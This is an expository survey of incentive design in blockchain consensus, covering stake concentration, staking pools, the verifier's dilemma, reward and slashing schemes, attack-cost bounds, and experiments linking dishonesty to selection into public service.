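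One common measure of how widely stake is spread is the Nakamoto index, the smallest number of participants who together hold more than half of the participating stake. Ferraioli and colleagues assume that holders think only one round ahead and value a rise in the coin's price more than the coins they could win. They prove that each round has a single equilibrium, in which everyone below a certain stake takes part and everyone above it abstains.

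A reward rule may pay the most capable node, such as the one with the fastest hardware. In one example, three holders start with one coin each, the coin's price equals the Nakamoto index, and the most capable participant wins a new coin in every round.

| Round | Coins at the start | Who takes part | Index | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | everyone | 2 | first holder |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | everyone | 2 | first holder |
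| 3 | 3, 1, 1 | second and third holders | 2 | second holder |
| 4 | 3, 2, 1 | everyone | 2 | first holder |
| 5 | 4, 2, 1 | everyone | 1 | first holder |

In round 3 the first holder would own three of the five participating coins, so joining would push the index down to 1. It would then have at most 4 coins at a price of 1, which is worth less than the 3 coins at a price of 2 that it keeps by staying out. By round 5 the index is 1 whether or not it joins, so it joins and wins every coin from then on. Ferraioli and colleagues prove that a rule that always pays the most capable participant can drive decentralization to its minimum and keep it there.

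The proposed remedies all weaken the preference for capable nodes. One picks the winner at random from the k most capable participants, which in the long run brings the Nakamoto index to about half of k. Another shares the reward equally among all participants, which invites Sybil attacks. For example, with stakes of 9, 4, 2 and 2, the largest holder can split its stake into two accounts of 4.5 coins each. It then collects two shares of the reward and raises the index from 1 to 2, while still owning more than half of the coins.

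The prediction that the richest will abstain depends on how strongly the price responds to concentration. Ferraioli and colleagues cite Bitcoin mining pools that cut their computing power when they neared half of the total. But the model leaves out running costs, which have the opposite effect. In the model, abstention can also make a network look safer than it is, because the absent holder keeps its coins and can return in the next round.

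### Minimum stakes

Some networks set an explicit minimum stake. Ethereum requires 32 ether to activate a validator. Brünjes and colleagues mention an early proposal to set the minimum at 1,500 ether, then worth more than $370,000.

Before the Pectra upgrade, 32 ether was both the minimum stake for a validator and the most it could earn rewards on, so a holder with 3,200 ether ran 100 validators. The upgrade raised the maximum to 2,048 ether and kept the minimum at 32, so the same holder can now run two. The number of validators can therefore fall sharply without anyone leaving.

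Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Effective-Balance Design in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake*, simulate the effect of changing the minimum. They estimate how much ether each of about 359,000 holders could stake. The holders include 4,017 addresses that staked directly and 134,133 users of Lido, a service that pools small deposits. The other 221,267 are artificial holders modeled on the Lido users. In the simulation, lowering the minimum from 32 to 30 ether increased the number of active validators by 5.9% and the total stake by 0.1%.

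Larger changes follow the same pattern. Raising the minimum from 1 ether to 17 cuts the number of active validators from 174,725 to 26,762, but total stake falls by only 3.6%. There are many small holders, but they own little ether, and the median Lido user in the data could stake only 0.78. Lowering the minimum would therefore increase the number of validators much more than the cost of buying a third of the stake.

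These figures depend on assumed costs and on counting each address as a separate person who would run a node. The model also has no fixed cost per node, only costs that grow with the stake. If a node costs the equivalent of 0.5 ether a year and staking yields 3%, its operator needs 16.7 ether to break even, and reducing the minimum stake below that would admit only people who lose money. The simulated gains at very low minimums are therefore probably too large.

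### Pools and delegation

Small holders can earn rewards without running a node by joining a pool. In a mining pool, members run their own machines and pay for the electricity, while an operator assembles the blocks and shares out the income. In proof of stake, holders delegate by assigning their voting weight to an operator. Brünjes and colleagues point out that delegators have no running costs.

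Kwon and colleagues distinguish the resources people own from their effective power, which is the total weight of the nodes they run. A delegator has no effective power, and the pool's operator has the effective power of the whole pool. If 10,000 holders delegate to ten operators, all their coins count towards the total, which makes a third of the stake more expensive to buy, but only ten people decide how to vote.

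Without a limit on pool size, a network may not be able to sustain even ten operators. Suppose a network pays 1,000 per period in proportion to stake and running a pool costs 10. A pool with 5% of the stake earns 50 and has 40 left for its members, or 8 for each 1% of the stake. A pool with 20% has 190 left, or 9.50 for each 1%. Members of the smaller pool gain by moving, and each move makes the larger pool more attractive. Brünjes and colleagues prove that under such a scheme no equilibrium has more than one pool. In their simulations with 100 holders, a single pool held all the stake after about 100 moves.

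Brünjes and colleagues propose that rewards stop growing once a pool reaches a target size. If the network wants ten pools, a pool with 20% of the stake earns no more than one with 10%. In the example, the larger pool would have 90 left for its members, or 4.50 for each 1% of the stake, compared with 9 in a pool of the target size, so members would leave. Operators may also keep a margin of the profit, which gives them a reason to start a pool. They prove that if holders look ahead to the size each pool will reach, this scheme has an equilibrium with the target number of equally sized pools.

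A trial on Cardano's test network came fairly close. The target was 100 pools. By June 2020 there were more than 900, but the first 100 controlled about 70% of the stake.

The limit applies to each pool, but one operator can open several under different names. Brünjes and colleagues therefore let the network pay more to pools whose operators commit stake of their own. An operator then needs ten times as much of their own money for ten pools as for one. However, a strong preference for such pools favors rich operators over those with low costs. The Cardano trial set this preference to zero.

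### Concentrated does not mean dishonest

Collusion is easier with fewer operators. If 600 operators have equal votes, 200 must cooperate to control a third of the votes, but with nine equal operators, only three must. These counts don't show whether any operator is faulty, since all nine may be honest and one attacker may own 200 of the 600 nodes.

The models of Chaidos and colleagues and of Arnosti and Weinberg sort nodes by size and cost, but neither model predicts whether the participants are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nodes are faulty and only the 100 largest join. If 10 of the participants are faulty, the faulty share among them is 10%, the same as in the population. If 40 are faulty, the share is 40%, and the selection bias is 30 percentage points. Fixed costs create a bias only if the faulty share differs between large and small operators.

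Break-even calculations can't identify faulty nodes, because an operator that keeps running at a loss may care about the network or may expect to profit from an attack.

Delegation lets a dishonest operator grow by paying for votes. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider (2022), in *Staking Pools on Blockchains*, model pools in which some agents are malicious and find that pools give honest holders higher returns but make the blockchain less secure. If pool owners can pay delegators whatever they like, malicious owners attract most of the stake by offering generous returns.

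Doing this can cost much less than buying coins. An operator who charges no commission and adds one percentage point to a 6% yield pays its delegators an extra $10 million a year on $1 billion of stake. Buying the same votes would cost $1 billion, and the buyer would bear the loss if an attack made the coins worthless, as it might. Delegators can move their coins if they become suspicious, but the operator needs their votes only until the attack is over.

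## Do the nodes that join do the work they are paid for?

A node that has joined still has to decide how much work to do. A validator is supposed to check every proposed block before signing it. It confirms that nobody is spending coins they don't have and, on networks that run programs, reruns each program in the block. Checking incurs the work cost, w, but a signature looks the same whether or not the signer checked the block, so a node can sign without checking and still be paid.

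Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma and argued that rational miners have good reason to accept blocks without validating them. In July of that year, the Bitcoin network split temporarily after some miners built on an invalid block without checking it. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, describe the same problem on Ethereum, which then still used proof of work and paid miners nothing for verifying blocks. Checking an ordinary payment takes very little computation, but rerunning a program stored on a blockchain can take an arbitrarily large amount.

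### When checking is worth the cost

In *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024) model the dilemma as a game. A randomly chosen participant proposes a block, and the others decide at the same time whether to check it and whether to sign it. If the signatures reach the quorum, k, the block joins the chain and each signer earns r. If that block is invalid, every participant also loses L, because the coin loses value. A block that falls short of the quorum brings no reward and no loss. The researchers assume that L is much larger than r, and r much larger than w.

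Compare a node that checks, and signs only valid blocks, with a node that signs everything:

- If the block is valid, both earn r, and the careful node is worse off by w.
- If the block is invalid and exactly k − 1 others sign it, the node's own signature decides. The blind signer gets r − L, while the careful node stops the block and loses only w.
- If the block is invalid and k or more others sign it, both lose L, but the blind signer at least collects r.
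- If the block is invalid and fewer than k − 1 others sign it, it fails either way, so checking only costs w.

Checking therefore pays if

P(block invalid) × [P(vote decides) × (L − r) − P(block passes anyway) × r] > w

When L is much larger than r and invalid blocks rarely pass, this is close to a simpler rule:

P(block invalid) × P(vote decides) × L > w

Suppose 1% of blocks are invalid, a vote decides the outcome one time in a thousand, and L is 10,000. The left side is then 0.1, so even with that much to lose, a node should spend at most 0.1 on checking a block.

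A node's chance of casting the deciding vote depends on how careful the others are. Suppose there are 100 participants and the quorum is 67. Ten participants are faulty and propose and sign only invalid blocks, so a tenth of all blocks are invalid. Let r be 10, w be 1 and L be 1,000. The table shows results for one of the other 90 nodes, assuming that each of its 89 non-faulty colleagues signs blindly with the same probability.

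| Probability that each colleague signs blindly | Chance that one vote decides on an invalid block | Average gain from checking instead of signing blindly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −1.0 |
| 50% | 0.4% | −0.6 |
| 63% | 8.7% | 7.2 |
| 80% | 0.01% | −2.0 |
| 100% | 0% | −2.0 |

Checking is worth its cost only when the probability that another node skips it is between about 52% and 71%. Below 52%, a node can rely on the others and stop checking, which pushes the probability up towards 52%. At that point about 2% of invalid blocks get through. Above 71%, invalid blocks usually pass whatever one node does, so the remaining checkers stop too. Every node then loses an average of 100 per block because none will spend 1 on checking. A node that resumed checking alone would spend the 1 and still lose the 100.

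### Why honest colleagues weaken the incentive

Both probabilities in the rule fall as a network becomes more honest. Invalid blocks become rare because few participants propose them, and those that appear cannot reach the quorum. If almost everyone else is honest, a node that signs without checking earns r on every valid block, while one that checks earns r − w.

In Reynouard and colleagues' analysis, it can be an equilibrium without fines for every rational node to check only if exactly k − 1 nodes are faulty, so that each rational node's vote decides. With 100 participants and a quorum of 67, that means 66 faulty nodes, and the other 34 could never approve a valid block. If the quorum were at most half the participants, give or take one vote, the rational nodes could approve valid blocks, but one more faulty node would let invalid blocks through.

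Reynouard and colleagues trace the difficulty to a conflict between two fields. Distributed systems engineers try to ensure that no single node can cause a failure, but game theorists predict that a selfish node will not contribute to the common good if its action makes no difference.

### Fines and planted errors

One remedy is to fine any node that signs an invalid block, whether or not the block passes. A node can then have a reason to check even when its vote doesn't change the outcome. With a fine of 1,000 and a checking cost of 1, checking pays if more than 0.1% of blocks are invalid. But if the network has no faulty nodes, there are no invalid blocks and no fines, so signing without checking is still the better choice.

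Reynouard and colleagues therefore add planted errors, an idea they take from TrueBit, a system for verifying outsourced computations. Now and then, a private lottery gives the proposer the right to propose an invalid block on purpose. The proposer waits for others to sign it and later reveals the proof that it had this right. It collects the normal reward, and the network fines the signers. Because nobody else can tell in advance which blocks are traps, a careful node has to check them all. Checking beats blind signing whatever the other nodes do if

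probability of a trap > (r + w) / fine

With r = 10, w = 1 and a fine of 1,000, traps must make up more than 1.1% of blocks. The reward appears in the formula because a blind signer might also be paid for invalid blocks that get through. With these two changes, checking is an equilibrium for rational nodes no matter how few nodes are faulty, as long as the faulty nodes cannot stop valid blocks by refusing to sign.

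Twenty nodes could still agree that one of them checks each block and tells the rest, which would cut each node's cost to a twentieth of w. Larger groups save more, and a faulty member could get the whole group to sign an invalid block. Paying part of the fine to whoever reports an offender would tempt members to betray each other, but Reynouard and colleagues note that members who cooperate on every block may value the continuing savings more than a single payment.

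The protocol also cannot fine a node that signs nothing, because such a node looks the same as one with a broken connection. Doing nothing therefore remains an equilibrium if nobody expects the others to sign.

Other designs pay nodes a bounty for finding a planted error instead of fining those that miss it. If 1% of blocks contain a planted error and checking a block costs 1, the bounty must be at least 100 to cover the cost of checking.

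### Committees without altruists

*Rationals vs Byzantines in Consensus-based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2019) models a committee of faulty and rational members. One member proposes a block, and if it fails, the next member proposes another. Checking and voting both cost money, and only those who voted for an accepted block receive the reward r. Every rational member loses L if the committee accepts an invalid block. L is larger than r, r is larger than the cost of checking, and checking costs more than voting. Faulty members propose invalid blocks and vote only for those.

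Three kinds of outcome are possible.

Invalid blocks pass if the quorum is so low that the faulty members can reach it alone. With ten members, a quorum of four and four faulty members, the six rational members can't stop an invalid block, so they vote without checking and collect the reward r. *Committee-based Blockchains as Games Between Opportunistic players and Adversaries*, a later version of the work by Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, shows that this can also happen with very few faulty members. If every rational member expects the others to vote without checking, none can change the result by checking.

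If the faulty members can't reach the quorum alone, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody votes and no block passes, for the same reason that an empty network can persist in the quorum game. Repaying the cost of voting would help because votes are visible, but this doesn't work for checking, which nobody can observe. Halaburda, He and Li (2022), in *An Economic Model of Consensus on Distributed Ledgers*, find a similar gridlock even when checking and sending messages are free. In their model, a node that commits to a block incurs a penalty if the other rational nodes don't commit, so a node that expects the others to hold back holds back too.

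**Only valid blocks pass.** In this equilibrium, some members check blocks and the others vote blindly. With 100 members, ten of them faulty, and a quorum of 67, the first 44 members in the order check and the last 56 do not. In the worst case, an invalid block gets votes from the ten faulty members and the 56 blind voters, for a total of 66, one short of the quorum. Each of the 44 therefore knows that skipping its check could let an invalid block through.

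The proof requires L to be large enough, which in this example means around 35,000 times the cost of checking. A checker's vote decides the outcome only if all ten faulty members are among the first 44. If any of them are among the last 56, some of the blind votes are faulty votes too, and the block falls further short of the votes it needs. With the faulty members placed at random, a rational checker's vote decides the outcome for about three in 10,000 invalid first proposals, and only a tenth of first proposals are invalid.

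The later version recommends writing the division of labor into the protocol so that members know who should check. It also suggests lowering the quorum to one more than the maximum number of faulty members, or 11 in this example, so that every rational member has a reason to check. With a quorum of 11 out of 100, two conflicting blocks could both collect enough votes, but this cannot happen in the model, where messages always arrive and a proposer can send only one block.

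Reynouard and colleagues object to an earlier form of this division of labor because it depends on knowing the exact number of faulty members. If there were 11 faulty members instead of 10, an invalid block could get 11 + 56 = 67 votes and pass.

### Paying nodes without knowing who worked

Many blockchains save space by compressing signatures into a proof that enough nodes signed. The proof does not list the signers, because the list would take up the space saved. Chaidos and colleagues point out that a network using compressed signatures cannot pay only the nodes that did the work. Its designers may therefore be tempted to pay every node it selected, or even every node that registered.

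In a variant of their participation game with "retraction", a selected node can skip its work, save w and still receive r if the others reach the quorum. It does the work only if

r × P(exactly k − 1 of the other contributors selected) ≥ w

This is the verifier's rule again, with the lost reward in place of L.

Chaidos and colleagues give an example with 60 nodes, a quorum of 13 and a selection probability of 0.3. If r is ten times w and the joining cost is at most about 14% of r, there is an equilibrium in which all 60 nodes register but only 48 are willing to work. Before the joining cost, each of the 12 free riders earns 0.216r per period, slightly more than the 0.208r each contributor earns. The protocol makes progress in only 72% of periods, compared with 94% if all 60 did their work, although Chaidos and colleagues describe the participation as high.

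The network can get every node to work by paying more, but this is expensive when it cannot detect which nodes worked. The table applies the model to the same 60 nodes and leaves out the joining cost.

| Nodes that the network pays when it makes progress | Reward needed for all 60 to work | Average payout per period |
|---|---|---|
| Selected nodes whose work it has verified | 1.04w | 18w |
| All selected nodes | 32w | 557w |
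| All registered nodes | 32w | 1,814w |

On average the protocol selects 18 nodes, whose work costs 18w. Without a record of who worked, a shirker risks only its reward for that period, and only when its contribution is decisive. This happens in about 3% of selections, so the reward must be about 32 times the cost of the work.

Chaidos and colleagues also prove that paying every registered node costs more in total than paying only the selected ones, even if no node can skip its work. But their comparison for that case omits the fact that the network pays only when it makes progress. If the average payout accounts for this, both methods cost the same at their minimum rewards, because each node breaks even. Paying every node costs more when nodes can shirk, or when the network pays more nodes the same reward each.

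### Registering without being ready to work

In the retraction game, nodes incur the cost of work only when the protocol selects them. Some operators have to reserve computing power or bandwidth beforehand and pay for it even if it stays idle. Zhang models this case in an October 2026 paper. A node can stay out, register without reserving anything, or register and commit capacity. The network can pay one reward for registering and another for verified work, and it pays both only if the protocol makes progress.

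There is no equilibrium in which every node registers but commits no capacity. The protocol could not make progress and would pay nothing, so each node would save its registration cost by staying out. But some nodes can register and do nothing while others supply the capacity.

If all nodes have the same selection probability, paying only for verified work is one of the cheapest ways to get every node to commit. For example, a network has 100 nodes, a quorum of 10 and a selection probability of 0.2. Each node pays 1 to register and another 1 to reserve capacity, and gets no public value from the protocol. The network must pay out at least 200 per period on average to cover the nodes' total cost. It can do this by paying about 10 for each verified contribution and nothing for registration, or about 5 for each contribution and about 1 for registration. If it shifted any more of the money to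 registration, nodes would gain by registering without reserving capacity.

Zhang prefers to pay nodes only for work they do, because a node that registers without capacity then always loses money. Paying this way removes every equilibrium with idle registrants and costs nothing extra. The empty network remains an equilibrium, as in the basic game.

The result changes when selection probabilities differ. In Zhang's example, one contribution is enough for progress, and the protocol selects the first of two nodes a third of the time and the second two thirds of the time. Each node pays 2 to register and 3 to reserve capacity. If the network pays only for work, the reward must be 15 for the first node to cover its cost of 5. The second node then receives 10 on average, twice its cost, and the average total payout is 15. A reward of 3 for registration and 8 for work also gives the first node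 5, but the second receives only 7.67, so the total falls to 12.67. The registration reward lowers the total because both nodes receive it equally often, while the work reward goes mostly to the node selected more often.

Registration rewards can also reverse the usual pattern in which the nodes with the highest selection probabilities do the work. In another example, a node with a selection probability of 0.5 registers, does nothing and earns 0.37 per period, while one with a probability of 0.4 commits its capacity and earns 0.01.

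Zhang assumes that each user controls one identity, so the model does not show how many fake accounts a registration reward would attract. It also assumes that a node that has reserved capacity will do the work if selected. A verified contribution in this sense could still be a signature on a block that the node never checked.

### Paying for relayed messages on Algorand

Verifying work is especially hard when most participants send no messages of their own. At each step of Algorand's protocol, a private lottery picks a small committee to propose or vote, and the other nodes are supposed to pass messages on. The network originally paid every account in proportion to its balance, whether or not its owner ran a node. Liao, Golab and Zahedi (2023), in *IRS*, prove that running a node was not an equilibrium under these payments, because an owner who switched a node off received the same money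 without the cost of running it.

Their alternative, an incentive-compatible reward scheme or IRS, pays committee members for their votes. Each vote must also list the nodes from which the voter received valid messages in the previous step, and the listed nodes earn a baseline reward. Taking part is an equilibrium if, at each step,

baseline reward × (1 − faulty probability) + committee reward ≥ baseline cost / q + committee cost

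The faulty probability, the chance that any given node is faulty, lowers the expected baseline reward because Liao and colleagues assume that faulty voters leave non-faulty nodes off their lists. The baseline cost is divided by the selection probability, q, because a node incurs this cost at every step but earns the baseline reward only when the lottery selects a peer that will list it.

On Algorand, q is very small because the lottery treats each unit of stake as a separate ticket. Liao and colleagues estimate that one step costs a cloud-hosted node 0.0064 Algos, the network's coin. If the committee that lists it has 1,500 tickets out of 25 billion, the baseline reward has to be about 134,000 Algos. For a home computer, they estimated baseline rewards of 815 to 2,627 Algos per step, when the network was paying only 20 to 30 Algos per block.

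Liao and colleagues explain that these figures assume one ticket per node. The average node had about 40 million tickets, and its costs would not rise in proportion, so the necessary rewards should be much lower. They did not calculate how much lower, so their results are better evidence for the idea of the scheme than for its affordability. The scheme would also add about 4.5 megabytes of traffic per node for each block, when the average block was 40 kilobytes.

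The equilibrium also requires that each node be faulty independently with a probability below one third, that messages arrive within a known time, and that the network be so large that one absence makes no difference. It assumes that a non-faulty node either runs all the software or switches off. IRS can therefore reward a node for relaying and voting, but it can't detect one that does both and skips the checking.

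### What a count of honest participants hides

When participants are divided into faulty and honest, the careless and idle usually count as honest because they aren't trying to do harm. Suppose again that 10 of 100 participants are faulty, well below one third, and that 67 signatures make a block final.

Whether the network rejects invalid blocks depends on how many of the other 90 check. If 56 of them sign blindly, an invalid block gets at most 66 signatures and fails, but one more blind signer is enough for it to pass. Like faulty nodes, idle participants can stop the network, and 24 are enough if the ten faulty nodes refuse to sign valid blocks. Blind signers do not help finalize two conflicting blocks as long as they sign only one block at a time, so in that respect they are less dangerous than faulty nodes.

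If the network records individual signatures, the records show who has stopped signing but not who has stopped checking, because a valid block gets 90 signatures whether all 90 signers check it or none do. Planting errors in some blocks would give an estimate of how many don't check. If 40 participants signed a block with a planted error, at least 30 of the 90 supposedly honest ones had not checked it.

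## Does a larger reward make the participants more honest?

Suppose there are 900 honest nodes, with joining costs spread evenly from 0 to 20, and 100 faulty nodes, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 10. At a reward of 5, a quarter of the honest nodes and half of the faulty ones join. That makes 225 honest participants and 50 faulty ones, a faulty share of 18%, compared with 10% in the population. Doubling the reward to 10 doubles both groups, so the faulty share stays at 18%. By then every faulty node has joined, so a larger reward attracts only honest ones. The faulty share falls to 13% at a reward of 15 and to 10% at 20, when everyone takes part.

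The improvement is expensive. At a reward of 5, the network pays out 1,375 per period. The payout rises to 5,500 at a reward of 10 and to 20,000 at a reward of 20. Raising the reward from 5 to 10 doubles the number of participants but does not change the faulty share.

Other costs lead to other results, as the table shows for the same 900 honest and 100 faulty nodes.

| Costs of honest nodes | Costs of faulty nodes | Faulty share at reward 5 | At 10 | At 15 | At 20 |
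|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 0 to 10 | 18% | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0 to 20 | 0 to 2 | 31% | 18% | 13% | 10% |
| 0 to 20 | 5 to 15 | 0% | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 0 for half of them, 10 to 20 for the rest | 0 to 10 | 10% | 18% | 13% | 10% |

Raising the reward lowers the faulty share only if it increases the number of honest participants by a larger percentage than the number of faulty ones. If the faulty nodes all have very low costs, they join at almost any reward, and every raise after that helps. If half of the honest nodes are hobbyists who would participate for almost nothing, a small raise brings in only faulty nodes and increases the faulty share. The faulty share returns to 10% in every row because a reward of 20 attracts the whole population.

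### Cheating with dice

Nobody has measured what joining costs faulty operators. Like protocol designers, governments want to recruit honest people but cannot see who is honest. Economists have therefore tested whether people who want government jobs cheat more than others.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times and report the results. Higher numbers earned more money. No single report could prove a lie, but honest totals follow known odds. About 34% of the students reported totals so high that only 1% of honest students would be expected to report them. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

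Hanna and Wang also tested whether dice totals predicted conduct at work. They gave the same task to 165 government nurses whose attendance inspectors had checked at random over two years. Nurses with totals above the median were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. However, only 9% of the nurses reported totals above the level that 34% of the students exceeded, so the nurses cheated less than the students who might apply for government jobs.

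A similar experiment in Denmark had the opposite result. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, invited 3,000 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to an online survey, and 862 gave usable answers. In each of 40 rounds, students thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on the screen and then reported the number they had thought of. A match earned 2 kroner, about 33 US cents. An honest student should match about 6.7 of the 40 rolls. If all the students had been honest, about 12% would have reported ten or more matches, but 73% did.

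The researchers turned each student's matches into an estimate of how often that student cheated:

cheat rate = 6/5 × (reported matches / 40 − 1/6)

A student who reported 20 matches has a cheat rate of 40%. The average cheat rate was 42%. Students who ranked public administration among their top two of eight career options cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

How much students care about money explains part of the difference. Students who gave all of a 15-kroner gift to charity cheated about 24 percentage points less than those who kept it, and were more likely to prefer public service. Students who ranked pay among the two most important features of a job cheated 8 points more and were 20 points less likely to prefer public service. Starting pay for these graduates in Denmark is about 5,000 kroner ($833) a month lower in government jobs than in private ones, so people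 who mainly want money tend to go elsewhere.

### What higher pay would do

Barfort and colleagues then asked each student to choose between their preferred public job and their preferred private job at nine different pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, the students who chose the public one had a cheat rate of 31%, compared with 43% for those who chose the private one. At the actual gap of about 5,000 kroner, the difference was 9 points. When the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more, the students who chose it cheated more than the rest. On average, each extra 1,000 kroner a month for public jobs raised the cheat rate of the students who chose them by about 0.4 points relative to the rest.

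The survey questions were hypothetical, but by the end of 2017, 155 of the students had graduated and found work, and their answers predicted their actual jobs well. The difference in cheating between the sectors among these graduates was about the same as in the survey, but with so few people it could have been due to chance. The survey also had a selection problem, because only 29% of the invited students took part. Adjusting for the characteristics in the university's records did not change the result.

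The Indian and Danish results can both follow from a rule that Hanna and Wang use to describe who applies. Leaving out the cost of the entrance exam, a person applies if

government wage + other benefits > private wage

Besides the wage, a government job can offer the satisfaction of serving the public and income from bribes. If the government pays 80 and private firms pay 100, someone who expects 30 in bribes applies, but an honest person with no special interest in the work does not. Raising the wage to 105 would bring in the honest person too. Where bribes are rare, only people who value public service at more than 20 apply at 80, and raising the wage to 105 also brings in people who mainly want the money. In both cases, higher pay makes the applicants more like the rest of the population.

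Hanna and Wang did not vary pay, so nobody has tested the first half of this account in India. Barfort and colleagues note that in many developing countries government jobs pay considerably more than private ones. Some of the Indian students who cheated may therefore have wanted a government job for the salary, without thinking about bribes. Both papers cite an experiment by Alatas and colleagues, with 60 Indonesian students, that found no link between taking part in bribery in a game and wanting a government job.

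*A Formal Model of Corruption, Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2015) shows how a country can get stuck with widespread corruption because it attracts dishonest applicants to public service, who then keep it widespread. A clean government can also stay clean by attracting honest applicants. A network in which everyone expects an attack can get stuck in the same way as the corrupt country.

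The experiments apply only loosely to protocols. A player who misreports a die roll takes a payment that nobody can prove they did not earn, as does a validator that signs a block without checking it. Attacking a ledger takes planning, money and usually accomplices, so a willingness to cheat for 33 cents is weak evidence that someone would attack one. Faulty nodes also include broken machines, whose owners may be honest. Governments also choose among applicants, while a permissionless protocol accepts anyone who can pay for voting weight.

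The direction of the effect is more useful than its size. If a network's first operators run nodes out of conviction, it resembles the Danish civil service, and raising the reward is likely to attract people who care more about money. Hanna and Wang's account fits a network whose early members came because there was something to steal, and higher pay could reduce their share of the membership.

### Paying participants not to attack

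Many people who join for the money will follow the rules as long as this pays better than breaking them. For these rational nodes, the size of the reward matters differently, because it affects how much an attack costs.

Budish derives the link in three steps, starting with the free-entry condition N × c = P, where N is the amount of computing power or stake, c is the cost of one unit for the time it takes to add a block, and P is the reward per block.

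The second step is to calculate the cost of an attack. An outsider needs A times the resources of all the honest participants together, with A above 1, for as long as it takes to add t blocks. This costs A × N × c × t. The attack is not worthwhile if that exceeds V, the value of what the attacker could gain.

The third step replaces N × c with P, which gives

P > V / (A × t)

The reward must therefore be large compared with the gain from a single attack, and the network must pay it for every block for as long as the network exists. In Budish's main example, the attacker spends an hour making payments that it will later reverse, and the recipients wait another hour before handing over what it bought. The cheapest such attack uses 59% of all computing power for about 14 blocks, so A × t is about 20 and the reward for each block must be at least 5% of V.

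Longer waits make an attack more expensive and reduce the reward that the network needs.

| Time spent on reversible payments and waiting | Reward per block as a share of V | Yearly rewards needed if V is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8.55% | $4.5 trillion |
| 2 hours | 5.00% | $2.6 trillion |
| 6 hours | 1.99% | $1.0 trillion |
| 1 day | 0.57% | $301 billion |
| 1 week | 0.09% | $48 billion |

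With two hours, protecting against a $40 billion attack would take $105 trillion a year in rewards, about as much as the world produced in 2023. Bitcoin's miners received about $250,000 per block on average in the years before Budish's 2024 draft. If the reward per block must exceed 5% of an attack's value, that protects only against attacks worth less than $5 million.

A larger reward does make rational participants more reliable, but it has to grow in proportion to the appeal of an attack. If an attack becomes a thousand times as attractive, the reward must be a thousand times as large. Budish compares this with hiring enough guards at a bank to defeat any robbery by force. Ordinary banks need far fewer guards because robbers also fear the police and prison, and one police force and court system can protect many banks.

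Yet nobody has carried out such an attack on Bitcoin. Budish's explanation is that the attacker might lose its machines' value as well as its running costs. Bitcoin mining chips are useless for almost anything else, so they would become nearly worthless if an attack ruined the currency. The condition then becomes

P > (r / μ) × V

where r is now the cost of capital for the time it takes to add one block and μ is the share of mining costs that goes on machines. With a yearly cost of capital of 50% and a μ of 0.4, r / μ is about 0.002%, so the network needs only 1/2,500 of the reward it needed before. A reward of $250,000 implies that miners own machines worth about $12.5 billion, and an outsider would have to risk at least as much.

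This protection depends on the currency collapsing, which would hurt every honest holder and could also be the attacker's aim. In April 2024, traders held about $24 billion of open contracts on Bitcoin's future price on cryptocurrency exchanges and another $9 billion on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. An attacker who had bet on the price falling could profit even if the attack made their own machines worthless.

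### What slashing adds, and where it stops

A proof-of-stake protocol can take an attacker's capital, a penalty called slashing, and leave everyone else's alone. If staked coins could earn 4% a year elsewhere, rewards of $400 million a year support about $10 billion of stake. Holding a third of that for a day costs an attacker about $365,000 in lost income. Losing it through slashing costs $3.3 billion, about 9,000 times as much. The size of the reward still matters, because halving it would halve the stake, but with slashing each dollar of reward adds far more to the cost of an attack.

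Budish and colleagues call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if every attack costs the attacker money without harming honest participants. Their protocol has this property against any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake, under the conditions set out earlier.

The two-thirds limit exists because the remaining participants have to agree on the punishment. With 100 units of stake and a quorum of 67, an attack succeeds only if at least 34 units sign two conflicting blocks, and anyone can see which units did. An attacker with 60 units that uses 34 this way has 26 left against 40 honest units, so the honest side can outvote it and confiscate the 34. An attacker with 70 units has 36 left against 30, so it can block the punishment until it has withdrawn its coins.

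The coins must also stay locked for longer than any attack could last, or the attacker could sell them before anyone noticed. Budish notes that only a fraction of the coins can be locked up if people are to use the currency for anything else. The reward should therefore not be so large that every holder locks up their coins.

Slashing is much weaker against participants who halt a network by not voting, since a silent participant may only have lost its connection. Ethereum therefore takes stake from silent validators only gradually. Budish calculates that halting it for a day would cost 0.09% of the honest stake, a week 4.7% and two weeks 20.5%. He concludes that a proof-of-stake network that became important to global finance would probably need outside support, such as the law, against these attacks and against anyone with more than two thirds of the stake.

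### When following the rules pays best

Participants can also break rules in ways that fall well short of an attack. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* studies two of these, going offline for a while and producing two conflicting blocks. In its model, everyone starts by following the rules. One participant at a time may then switch to its most profitable strategy if that gains it more than a small amount, ε. A protocol is compliant with respect to an infraction if no series of such switches leads a participant to commit it.

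Compliance is easier to achieve than a Nash equilibrium because a protocol counts as compliant as long as no participant commits the infraction in question, even if some depart from the rules in harmless ways. Following the rules is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when the protocol is compliant with respect to every possible infraction.

Whether a larger reward helps depends on how the network pays. It does not help if participants receive it whether or not they work. Some networks pay each participant in proportion to its stake as long as somebody produces a block. If running a node costs nothing, following the rules is then an equilibrium, because nothing a participant does changes its income. If running a node has a real cost, participants gain by switching off, as under Algorand's original payments. For example, if a network pays 10,000 per period to 100 equal stakeholders and each spends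 5 on its node, each earns 95 with the node on and 100 with it off. Doubling the total reward raises these figures to 195 and 200, so the gain from switching off is still 5.

Networks can instead pay for each block that ends up on the chain, so a participant that is offline when its turn comes loses the reward. With this kind of payment and negligible costs, proof of work is compliant. Proof of stake with one block producer at a time is compliant when every message arrives promptly, but not when the network loses some messages.

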